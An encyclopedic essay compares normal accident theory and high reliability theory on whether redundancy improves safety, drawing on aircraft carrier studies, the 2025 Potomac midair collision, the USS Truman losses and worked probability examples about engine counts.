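# Normal accident theory and high reliability theory on the value of redundancy

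## The two theories and the meaning of redundancy

Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are social science theories about why organizations running dangerous technologies have serious accidents or avoid them. Their proponents disagree about whether a dangerous operation becomes safer with a second check, such as a spare pump, a second pilot, or an inspector who goes over another inspector's work. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan, the leading figures in normal accident theory, argue that in some systems such additions can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, whose field studies gave rise to high reliability theory, found these checks central to the safe running of aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The question arises wherever people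 rely on layers of checks, including at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### What redundancy is

Redundancy means having more components, people or checks than a task needs, so that if one fails, another can do its work. Although the word suggests waste in everyday English, *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), a study of aviation regulation, points out that engineers associate it with safety. Some redundant parts run all the time and share the load. For example, a Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly relatively safely on one. Others, such as backup generators, sit idle until the system needs them. A spare can be as small as a second capacitor on a circuit board or as large as a missile. In the 1950s, the US Air Force relied on extra missiles to make sure a mission succeeded.

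Redundancy can take the form of duplication or overlap. In duplication, two units do the same job, as the engines of a 747 do. In overlap, two units have different jobs but share some functions. An airliner's engines push it forward and its rudder turns it, but a crew can also steer roughly by varying the power of the engines on either side. In public policy, Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* treats the US food-stamp program and the tax credit for low earners as redundant because both relieve poverty.

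### The arithmetic of backups

The theory of redundancy began with computers. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine with unreliable parts could give dependable answers. At the time, according to Downer, he was struggling to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Long chains of parts are fragile even when each part is good. If all 100 steps of a process must succeed, and each does so 99 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

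Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same information into several identical machines and accept the majority answer. Suppose each of three machines gives a wrong answer with probability η. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three do, which has probability η³. The total probability of a wrong majority answer is therefore 3η² − 2η³. If each machine errs once in a hundred runs, the majority errs about three times in ten thousand.

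As von Neumann stated, the result requires that the machines' errors be independent and that something count the votes. If the vote counter malfunctions with probability ε, the final error probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), which can never fall below ε as long as ε is less than one half. When ε reaches one sixth, repeated voting no longer helps, and the error probability approaches one half. Von Neumann got around this limit by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines instead of one, which can make the error as small as the designer likes but requires many more parts.

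Most safety engineering uses a simpler sum. Take two parts, either of which can do the whole job, so that the system fails only if both fail. The parts have independence if one's failure does not change the chance that the other fails, and in that case the probability that both fail is the product of the separate probabilities. If each fails with probability 0.0001 over a given period, both fail with probability

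0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001.

A second part has cut the chance of failure ten-thousandfold. With n such parts, each failing with probability p, the figure is pⁿ.

Besides guiding design, this multiplication rule lets engineers demonstrate reliability too high to observe in a laboratory. The US Federal Aviation Administration asks that safety-critical elements of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A single unit would have to run for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers can instead measure how often each part fails and multiply, which is why Downer describes redundancy as a tool for proving reliability as well as for achieving it. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. The full formula multiplies the first part's chance of failure by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. A common-mode failure, in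 which one cause disables several backups together, can make that second number far larger than the rule assumes.

### Landau's defence of duplication

Scholars of government were slower than engineers to see value in redundancy. As late as 2011, Doran described the dominant academic position as favoring the removal of as much redundancy from government as possible. Such redundancy is easy to find. Doran cites eighty-two federal programs to improve teacher quality and more than a dozen agencies involved in food safety.

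The political scientist Martin Landau had attacked that position in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for an impaired rudder. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and asked why public agencies should be built on the opposite principle.

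Part of the case for redundancy was von Neumann's arithmetic. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reprints a passage in which Landau writes that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability." If each unit fails one time in ten, independently of the others, two will fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. A few extra units may therefore be enough to make a system highly reliable.

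Landau also argued that an organization with the absolute minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. Landau therefore wanted agencies that were unsure what would work to run several competing strategies separately and at the same time, as an experimenter uses controls. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's passage on this to argue against single-project weapons buying. Unlike a spare, such as a backup generator that takes over when the main one stops, a second estimate or inspector is useful when the first is wrong and nobody has noticed.

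Landau later joined the Berkeley faculty and sharpened his criticism. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, argue that the pursuit of efficiency strips an organization of its protective redundancies until the failure of one part can endanger the whole. In one of their examples, a Chrysler assembly line eliminated its parts inventory on the Japanese model. A strike soon afterwards idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because there were no parts in stock. Landau and Chisholm recommend that independent experts search a design for the flaws that could destroy the program, and that redundancy be added only at those points. They attribute a number of disasters to lean design, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, from which Perrow drew a very different lesson.

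### Perrow's theory

In 1979 over half the reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could cause misleading readings. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that prevented a complete meltdown, which could have breached the containment and released a great deal of radioactivity. The accident shows that a safeguard can be one of the failures that combine, but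 a single case cannot show whether the plant would have been safer without the device.

Perrow built a general theory on this case in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment, so people add redundancies, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no training manual covers. They get past the safeguards and confuse the operators, and if the system has no slack, they spread before anyone can intervene.

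Perrow uses the term "system accident" for an accident caused by the unforeseen interaction of several failures, rather than by the failure of one component. Normal accident theory holds that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. They are "normal" in the sense that they arise from the nature of the system. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

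Perrow charted about two dozen industries and institutions, using these two properties as the axes.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and work can wait while someone deals with either one. A dam is just as easy to understand, but people may see exactly what has gone wrong and still be unable to stop the damage from spreading. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it has enough slack to handle them. A colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, the university can retract a bad decision, and students can take courses in more than one order. A nuclear plant is also prone to unexpected interactions, but it lacks this slack. Its subsystems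 are close together and connected, its operators learn its condition from indirect indications, and its processes cannot pause while the operators work out what is happening.

Perrow notes that loosely coupled systems often have backups and substitutes by good fortune, like the colleague who can take over a class, while tightly coupled systems have only those that designers built in. Nuclear plants therefore depend more than universities on deliberate redundancy, but they are also where an added part is most likely to interact unexpectedly with the others.

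A system's place on the chart can change. Perrow says air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible, and critics have disputed where several industries belong. The theory also covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow does not count the losses at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil tanker as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. Component failures cause far more accidents than unforeseen interactions do. Perrow regards component-failure accidents as preventable, and his theory is consistent with spare parts and second checks preventing many of them. For complex and tightly coupled systems whose accidents could kill hundreds at once, Perrow's remedy is to abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign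 them with simpler interactions and more slack.

### The Berkeley project

The High Reliability Organizations Project began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, two or three years after Perrow's book. Its founders were La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the US Marine Corps; Rochlin, who had trained in physics; and Roberts, who studied behavior in organizations. The organizational theorist Karl Weick joined them soon afterwards. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, reports that both La Porte and Perrow served on the commission that President Carter convened after Three Mile Island.

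Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts started from a puzzle in Perrow's argument. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they grant that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in experience and theory, but observe that a few organizations do complex, hazardous work every day under tight coupling and time pressure, must not fail, and hardly ever do. They named three: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's management of its power grid, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. According to Bourrier, Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later, but Roberts lists it among the original three in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

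The group came to call such an organization a high reliability organization, meaning one that runs a hazardous technology, must avoid serious failure and almost always does. High reliability theory is the view, drawn from these field studies, that such organizations exist and that their practices explain why they so rarely have serious failures. The researchers meant the label to be exclusive and never gave it to NASA. Rochlin still had misgivings about it and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term, because "high reliability" suggests that the researchers had measured performance against a fixed standard.

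The high reliability group chose its cases because they appeared to succeed. Bourrier writes that the group decided at the outset which organizations qualified and never intended to test this on a large sample. A team of three studied two aircraft carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time, learning jobs on board and typing up notes every few hours when the pace of work allowed. Such fieldwork can show what successful crews do, but it cannot by itself show that those practices produce the success, because an organization that failed might have had the same practices and the project did not study one. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases by their outcome.

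Studying accidents has the opposite weakness. Perrow notes that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but no one examines the plants that had A and B and came to no harm. The Berkeley researchers did at least study hazardous organizations that had come to no harm, although they did not compare them with similar organizations that had failed.

### What each side holds about redundancy

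Sagan set the two bodies of work against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. La Porte denied that they competed and wanted his group's research to count as a continuation of Perrow's. Bourrier (2011) records in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that Perrow rejected this connection. The two positions do conflict on redundancy, at least.

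High reliability theorists hold that an organization can be more dependable than any of its members if it has several independent channels for communicating, deciding and acting. This is Sagan's summary of their view, as reported in the essay *High reliability organizations*. Rochlin and colleagues criticize management models that would cut such spare capacity in the name of efficiency. But Roberts writes that reliable organizations never depend purely on redundancy, and that their people also stay alert to what they may be missing.

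Perrow and Sagan hold that in complex, tightly coupled systems redundancy may do more harm than good. Backups add parts that can interact, and a single cause may disable all the backups. People may also do less because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking (also known as diffusion of responsibility). They may take more risks because backups make a system seem safer, which he calls overcompensation. Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In its subtitle, he states that adding security forces may reduce security.

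Both sides accept the multiplication rule, but they disagree about whether real backups fail independently and whether adding a backup changes the rest of the system, including the people in it.

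## How aircraft carriers and air traffic control use redundancy

The Berkeley researchers' most detailed example of people backing one another up is the aircraft carrier, whose crew launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. Nearly all crew members leave within about forty months, so the ship always has many beginners aboard. Rochlin and colleagues followed USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise through training and across the Pacific, under four captains. They found three forms of redundancy at sea: technical, supply, and decision or management redundancy.

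### Redundancy on board

Technical redundancy means duplicate equipment, such as a second computer or radar antenna, and warship designers build in as much of it as they can. Supply redundancy means carrying extra aircraft and spare parts, so the ship can continue flight operations when some aircraft need repair or do not come back.

Supply redundancy, in the form of extra aircraft and parts, makes a carrier less safe. The deck is so full that badly parked jets can block all the others. One of the researchers tried parking aircraft on the crew's scale planning model and jammed it so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard. Rochlin and colleagues write that carrying fewer aircraft and parts would considerably reduce many of the dangers of moving them. The Navy accepts those dangers because it needs the extra aircraft to fight. Even researchers who admire redundancy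 therefore describe a form of it that adds hazards. These hazards differ from the hidden interactions that worry Perrow, because everyone on deck can see the crowding.

The researchers were most interested in decision or management redundancy, the ways a crew makes sure that critical decisions are correct and timely. Cross-checks catch a wrong decision before it does harm, and fail-safe backups let someone else take over when a decision-making unit is out of action.

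The landing of an aircraft shows how cross-checks work. Almost everyone involved takes part in a continuous conversation over several channels at once, which sounds like chatter to a newcomer. Experienced crew members hardly attend to it while it matches what they expect, but they react almost instantly to anything that does not fit. Because they catch errors while doing their other jobs, the carrier does not need separate inspectors for this, but the crew must know one another's work well enough to recognize a wrong number.

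Fail-safe backup is harder to provide, since a ship has no room for extra departments. Rochlin and colleagues describe two ways to provide it without them. In "stressing the survivor", every unit normally works below its capacity, so that if one fails, the others can take over its tasks without serious overload. Suppose three teams share a job and each works at two thirds of its capacity. If one drops out, the other two can do the whole job by working at full capacity. If each had been working at 90 percent, the remaining two would have to work at 135 percent. The researchers saw this strategy used on the ship's bridge during a drill with simulated casualties.

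The other strategy, mobilizing reserves, uses a "shadow" unit of people who normally do something else but can take over the task in an emergency. It requires little space and few extra people but a great deal of training. The Navy relies heavily on this strategy. Its officers are generalists who change jobs often, and most of them, along with many senior enlisted sailors, know several tasks besides their own. Constant turnover therefore keeps the ship supplied with people who can fill in, even though it looks like a weakness.

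Relatively junior officers make crucial decisions in a carrier's Combat Direction Center, the fairly vulnerable room where the crew directs combat. The center depends on having a backup somewhere for each of its tasks, although no other room on the ship does the whole job. If the center cannot direct the fighter aircraft, for example, a radar plane or another ship in the group can. Even in calm periods, several people are "just watching" what the others do.

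Most of this redundancy is overlap rather than duplication. An event that disables the center is less likely to disable a stand-in on another ship than a duplicate at the next desk. But people who fill other posts leave their own empty, so these reserves protect a ship better against one or two losses than against many at once.

### Setting the arresting gear

A jet landing on a carrier uses a hook to catch one of several wires stretched across the deck. An engine below deck controls how hard each wire pulls, and the crew must set it for the weight and speed of each aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the wire can tear the hook out, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck.

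On the ships that Rochlin and colleagues studied, the crew guarded against these errors in stages. They first identified the approaching aircraft. Four teams, each in its own compartment, then set the four engines by hand. People in the control tower repeated the settings, as did people at the station of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot down. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening.

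Because the teams are separate, one team's mistake affects only one wire. All four settings can go wrong together only if the tower gives out wrong information, so the Navy puts further independent checks there. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), a critique of both theories, that at least three people have final control of the settings, and that the air boss, the officer who runs flight operations, supervises them.

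In April 1987 the Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing. Its crews had to set four arresting-gear engines for each landing, or about a million settings in all, and the ship had no recorded case of losing an aircraft to a setting error. On the newer Carl Vinson, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings. Experienced chiefs estimated that the whole fleet had had perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one per million settings, which they considered roughly comparable to the chance of a midair collision on a domestic airline flight.

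*Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization* (Roberts, 1990) uses nuclear-powered carriers as an example and proposes a test for high reliability organizations based on how many times they could have failed catastrophically but did not. The Enterprise had a quarter of a million such opportunities, one for each landing. But at the fleet's estimated rate, a ship would expect about one serious setting error in that many landings, so the Enterprise's clean record is good but not exceptional.

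The figures also don't show how much of the success is due to redundancy. Let *p* be the chance that a team sets an engine wrongly and *q* the chance that every check then misses the mistake. The one-in-a-million estimate covers only the rate of uncorrected errors, *p* × *q*. If teams make a mistake once in 1,000 settings, the checks must be stopping 999 out of every 1,000 mistakes. If teams make a mistake only once in 100,000 settings, the checks are stopping nine out of ten, and careful setting accounts for most of the low error rate. A record of corrected mistakes would settle the question, but Rochlin and colleagues note that the Navy did not count such mistakes as reportable and kept no record of them.

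### Extra pairs of eyes

Air traffic control adds watchers when the work gets heavier. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, by La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), describes how controllers gather around a colleague when traffic peaks and serve as "extra pairs of eyes". They can look for conflicts between aircraft that the colleague, busy talking to pilots, may have missed.

La Porte and Consolini describe this as part of a wider pattern in which the same people organize themselves differently as conditions change. In routine periods, they follow rank and standard procedures. When demand peaks, authority moves to whoever has the most relevant skill, regardless of rank, and colleagues help one another without waiting for orders. In an emergency, everyone takes up a role they have rehearsed.

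Rochlin and colleagues were surprised to find that carrier crews ran flight operations almost as equals. They had expected a constant series of formal orders and salutes. Officers argued out the next day's flying among themselves and appealed to a superior only in the rare cases when they could not agree.

A tower or ship that works this way does not need a second watcher at every screen all day. However, the arrangement depends on free colleagues being nearby and on someone noticing when the workload peaks. Social shirking among the helpers can also weaken it.

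### The conditions behind the record

The Berkeley researchers identified other conditions besides redundancy. La Porte and Consolini, whom Leveson and colleagues quote, write that leaders in these organizations give priority to both performance and safety, and that everyone agrees on those goals. The technology is also stable and familiar. Its operators "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" but still worry that they have not prepared for everything.

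Training on a carrier is continuous. Rochlin and colleagues call the ship "one gigantic school" in which nearly everyone is both a teacher and a student. A typical lieutenant commander is learning the current job, training juniors for theirs, and studying for the next post. This maintains a supply of people who can fill in for others or recognize a mistake over the radio.

Such training takes money and time at sea. When the Navy saved money by shortening one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They completed it, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. Outside scrutiny, another of the conditions, did not prevent this. The referees who graded the exercise adjusted their procedures to make up for the lost training.

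Finally, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations immediately on seeing danger, without asking a superior. Officers do not punish sailors for false alarms, and they often publicly congratulate those who were right. This rule makes the cross-checks effective, because a dozen listeners would be of little use if the one who noticed an error had to convince a chain of officers while the jet was approaching.

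Leveson and colleagues point out that this authority only lets a junior sailor abort a landing, which is almost always safe because few other aircraft are near a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway, as some near misses have shown. The pilot cannot see the whole situation, so letting one more person stop the operation may increase one danger while reducing another.

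### Are these systems tightly coupled?

This difference between carriers and airports is part of a larger objection by Leveson and colleagues, who argue that by engineering standards most of the systems the Berkeley group studied are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, because their designers avoided both properties. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that barely interact and limits how aircraft can pass between them. It also keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or divert them elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow classes space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favor loose coupling.

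If they are right, the carriers' success has limited bearing on Perrow's claim about redundancy. They accept that backups can reduce accidents caused by random part failures in a loosely coupled system, but deny that backups protect against design errors or against most accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Both schools could then be correct, because they would be describing different kinds of systems.

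The Berkeley researchers themselves concede much of the argument about air traffic control. Rochlin and colleagues say in a footnote that controllers deliberately stay well within safe limits by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Perrow likewise judged that the system had become less tightly coupled.

High reliability theorists have a better reply in the case of the carrier, because its crew creates some of the slack. A landing can be postponed only if someone notices in time that it should be. "Stressing the survivor" consists of spare capacity, which is a form of slack. Some moments are tightly coupled regardless of design. Once a jet has caught a wire, nobody can pause to think, so crews do their checking beforehand. On this view, redundancy helps to create loose coupling, so it makes little sense to credit loose coupling while dismissing redundancy.

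I find this reply persuasive about carriers but of limited use elsewhere.

A crew can create slack only where the technology allows a pause, and many hazardous processes can't be paused. The objection also implies that the same organizations should do worse when war or heavy traffic removes their slack, even if their people are just as skilled. Events in 2025 are relevant to both war and heavy traffic.

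### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

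The tower had separate positions for airplanes and helicopters, but one controller was working both on the night of the DCA midair collision. The tower was below its target staffing level, but the supervisor had enough people on duty to fill both positions, so the shortage was not the reason, Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The positions were already combined when the supervisor's shift began. Investigators could not find out why, because in June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring staff to record a reason.

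The controller recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling about ten aircraft. He thought about asking to split the positions, but then a helicopter left the area. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had twelve aircraft. With both positions staffed, one controller would have had seven airplanes and the other five helicopters.

Two other people in the tower were supposed to back him up. An assistant controller was responsible for warning him about conflicts, but she also had to monitor a second radio frequency because the positions had been combined. She was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the automatic conflict alert sounded. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without the breaks that controllers must take, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. He said afterwards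 that there had been no need to split the positions because only one helicopter was present at a time.

This is nearly the opposite of what La Porte and Consolini observed. When traffic peaked, colleagues in the building were free, but none came to help watch the screen. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate, and that the helicopter might then have received an earlier and more effective warning. Some controllers had told investigators that they preferred the combined position because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. A second controller adds a connection that can go wrong, as Perrow would expect, but the investigators judged that workload mattered more in this traffic.

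The remaining backups were not independent, because the surge in traffic that burdened the controller also burdened the assistant. The assistant was therefore least able to check the controller's work when the controller most needed it. Redundancy among people works as the multiplication rule suggests only if the backup is partly protected from the load that is overwhelming the person in charge.

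The slack that Leveson and colleagues regard as the real source of safety had also shrunk. The helicopter's crew had said they could see the jet and had asked for "visual separation", which replaces a set distance with the pilot's responsibility to keep clear. The conflict alert was audible only about twenty seconds before the collision. In an earlier experiment that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers took on average between 14 and 204 seconds to detect abnormal events. The NTSB's statement of probable cause put failures involving helicopter routes and an overreliance on visual separation ahead of the combined positions. A second controller might have helped, but would still have had very little room for error.

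### The losses of USS Harry S. Truman

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman deployed from September 2024 to May 2025 and fought Houthi forces in the Red Sea. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes four accidents from that deployment, including the loss of two jets from the ship in 2025.

One of these was a failed arrested landing on May 6. A jet caught the fourth wire, which broke, and the jet went into the sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes the investigation's finding that the crew had failed to install a washer. Without the washer to hold it in place, a large connecting pin crept out of position over at least 50 landings and then sheared off, AP reported.

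The cross-checks on the engine settings offered no protection here, because the dozen people involved were listening for a wrong weight, not checking for a loose pin. The other wires were not a backup either, because a jet that has caught the last one has already passed the rest. Navy Times (2016) described a similar failure on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, when a propeller plane caught the fourth and final cable and rolled off the deck, coming within 20 feet of the water before it climbed away. Rochlin and colleagues' estimate of one serious error per million covers only wrong settings, not other ways the gear can fail.

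Sailors who knew the equipment could have provided a second check on the maintenance, but the Truman had too few of them. Seck (2025), in *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?*, reports that only 14 of the 22 junior sailors assigned to the arresting gear got past basic familiarization. The chief in charge of them also knew little about how it worked. Too few sailors were available to fill the watch stations during flight operations, which made it hard for anyone to train for a higher qualification. Because it was short of people, the Truman had neither the spare capacity nor the stand-ins that the 1987 crews relied on.

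The other jet fell from the hangar on April 28, while the ship was turning sharply to avoid a missile. Sailors were moving it because it blocked a door that procedures required them to close. Its brakes did not hold, the deck was slippery because heavy flying had interrupted regular cleaning, and nobody had told the hangar crew about the turns. Several small failures combined, as in the accidents Perrow describes, but a designer could have foreseen a jet sliding on a slippery, tilting deck. The carrier's continuous conversation works only for the people included in it, and investigators thought that proper communication could have prevented the loss.

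Redundancy had already failed elsewhere in the group, where extra people were present but did not work as a check. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of the Truman's jets for enemy missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Fleet Forces Command lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. This is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a shipmate is making a mistake. AP reports that investigators found the sailors in the cruiser's combat center poorly trained and too reliant on technology. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

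These accidents fit the warning by Leveson and colleagues that the Berkeley team had observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights without major consequences. The Truman's captain told investigators that the crew had been flying almost every day since mid-March, and the pace took time away from maintenance. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues had already described the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it was not ready until well into the danger zone. On either account, the Truman's losses are better evidence that redundancy decays without training, staff and time than that it causes accidents.

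More recent accidents are harder to interpret. On September 28, 2026, a jet had an accident while landing on the Eisenhower (Seapower Magazine, *Two Navy Flyers Safely Recovered Following EA-18G Mishap*, 2026). The accident injured eight service members (Ceder, *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap*, 2026). A month later, the Navy reported that its most serious aviation and ship accidents had reached a ten-year high (Ceder, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, 2026). That count covers far more than carrier landings, and without the number of flights and days at sea, we can't tell from it whether each operation has become more dangerous.

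## How backups add complexity and coupling

On the Truman, checks failed partly because the ship had too few trained people to carry them out, but Perrow argues that even a backup in good working order can help cause an accident. Each safeguard is another part of the system, so it can contribute to the unforeseen interactions that cause system accidents. If the system is tightly coupled, there may be no time to stop the effects from spreading. Perrow therefore concludes that adding safeguards cannot remove the risk of a serious accident.

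A system whose safeguards prevent a hundred accidents and cause one is still risky, but it is far safer than it would be without them. To establish that a particular backup makes a system less safe, a critic must therefore show with numbers that it causes more harm than it prevents. Perrow did not deny that backups often prevent more harm than they cause. Downer quotes his remark in *Normal Accidents* that "two engines are better than one" and four better than two.

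### How a new part can cause trouble

Sagan writes in *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of a book about nuclear accidents, that "each additional precaution makes a system more complex." Ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs that could interact. A modern airliner has over a million parts, which form about 500 billion pairs, far more than any designer could examine. Most pairs never affect each other, however, so the number of parts is a poor guide to the danger. A spare pump in a separate building with its own power supply may add almost no new interactions. A small piece of metal in the wrong place can add a serious one.

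*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that in 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core, part of which melted. The accident would not have happened without the safeguard, so it is better evidence for Perrow than Three Mile Island, where a new safety device was only one of four failures. It shows that safeguards can be dangerous, but it is weak evidence about backups, because the zirconium was not strictly a backup for any other part.

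Downer reports that Perrow thought the space shuttle's extensive redundancy made its workings mysterious even to its designers. Downer also cites other researchers who believe that redundancy can make a system so complex that the complexity becomes the main source of unreliability. This is hard to test, because nobody has flown a shuttle without its backups for comparison.

### Two engines or four

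In simpler cases, arithmetic can show whether an extra part does more harm than good. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Each engine independently has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of these failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

Suppose first that the aircraft has two engines. Each has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of exploding, so the chance that at least one explodes is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The aircraft also crashes if both engines fail without exploding. Each does so with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and both do with probability 0.09² = 0.0081. The total chance of losing the aircraft is 0.0280, or 2.8 percent. With four engines, the same steps give

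(1 − 0.99⁴) + 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.0394 + 0.0001 = 0.0395,

or just over 3.9 percent. The two extra engines almost eliminate the chance of losing all power, but they nearly double the chance of an explosion.

In general, if an aircraft has n engines, each failing with probability p, and a share c of failures are explosions, the chance of losing it is

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ + (p(1 − c))ⁿ.

Keeping Downer's failure rate of one in ten and varying the share of explosions gives the following results.

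| Share of engine failures that destroy the aircraft | Chance of loss with two engines | Chance of loss with four engines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.18% | 0.41% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.90% | 1.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.80% | 3.95% |
| 4 in 10 | 8.20% | 15.07% |

Four engines are safer than two only if fewer than about one failure in 22 is an explosion. The last row uses Sagan's assumption, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines too. At Downer's failure rate, this makes even three engines worse than one, with an 11.5 percent chance of loss instead of 10 percent.

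Real engines fail far less often than those in Downer's example. This strengthens the case for having fewer of them, because the more reliable each engine is, the less an extra one helps and the more its own hazards matter. When failures are rare, two and four engines are equally safe if the share of failures that are explosions is about half the failure rate. If an engine failed once in 100,000 flights, two engines would be safer than four as long as more than one failure in 200,000 destroyed the aircraft. Boeing used a similar analysis, with very different probabilities, to conclude that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more. Sagan notes that cost also affects such decisions, and it too favors fewer engines.

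The US Federal Aviation Administration requires manufacturers to separate engines on the wing and to enclose them in casings that can contain broken fan blades. These measures lower the share of failures that destroy the aircraft, which makes extra engines more worthwhile. Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis* overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Using experience with airliner engines, he distinguishes failures that set off other failures from failures that share an outside cause. Downer's exploding engine is an example of the first type, which shielding and distance can help protect against.

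### When one failure spreads

United Airlines Flight 232 suffered an accident much like the one in Downer's example. In July 1989, the DC-10's tail engine exploded. The two wing engines still provided ample thrust, but fragments of the tail engine cut all three hydraulic systems that worked the flight controls, so the pilots could no longer steer normally.

The manufacturer gave each hydraulic system its own spare pumps and fluid reservoirs, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs. The industry thought the loss of all three systems impossible, Downer writes, so crews did not train for it. But the three hydraulic lines ran through one part of the fuselage, the design expert Don Norman writes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a commentary on Sagan's work. The engine and the hydraulic lines had different functions and were connected only by being close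 together, so a list of each system's parts would not have revealed the danger.

Flight 232 illustrates tight coupling better than interactive complexity, because a single failure, not a chain of small faults, destroyed the hydraulic backups at once. The three hydraulic systems were duplicates, but the aircraft also had redundancy in the form of overlap, which the explosion did not destroy. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the wing engines and saved some of the passengers.

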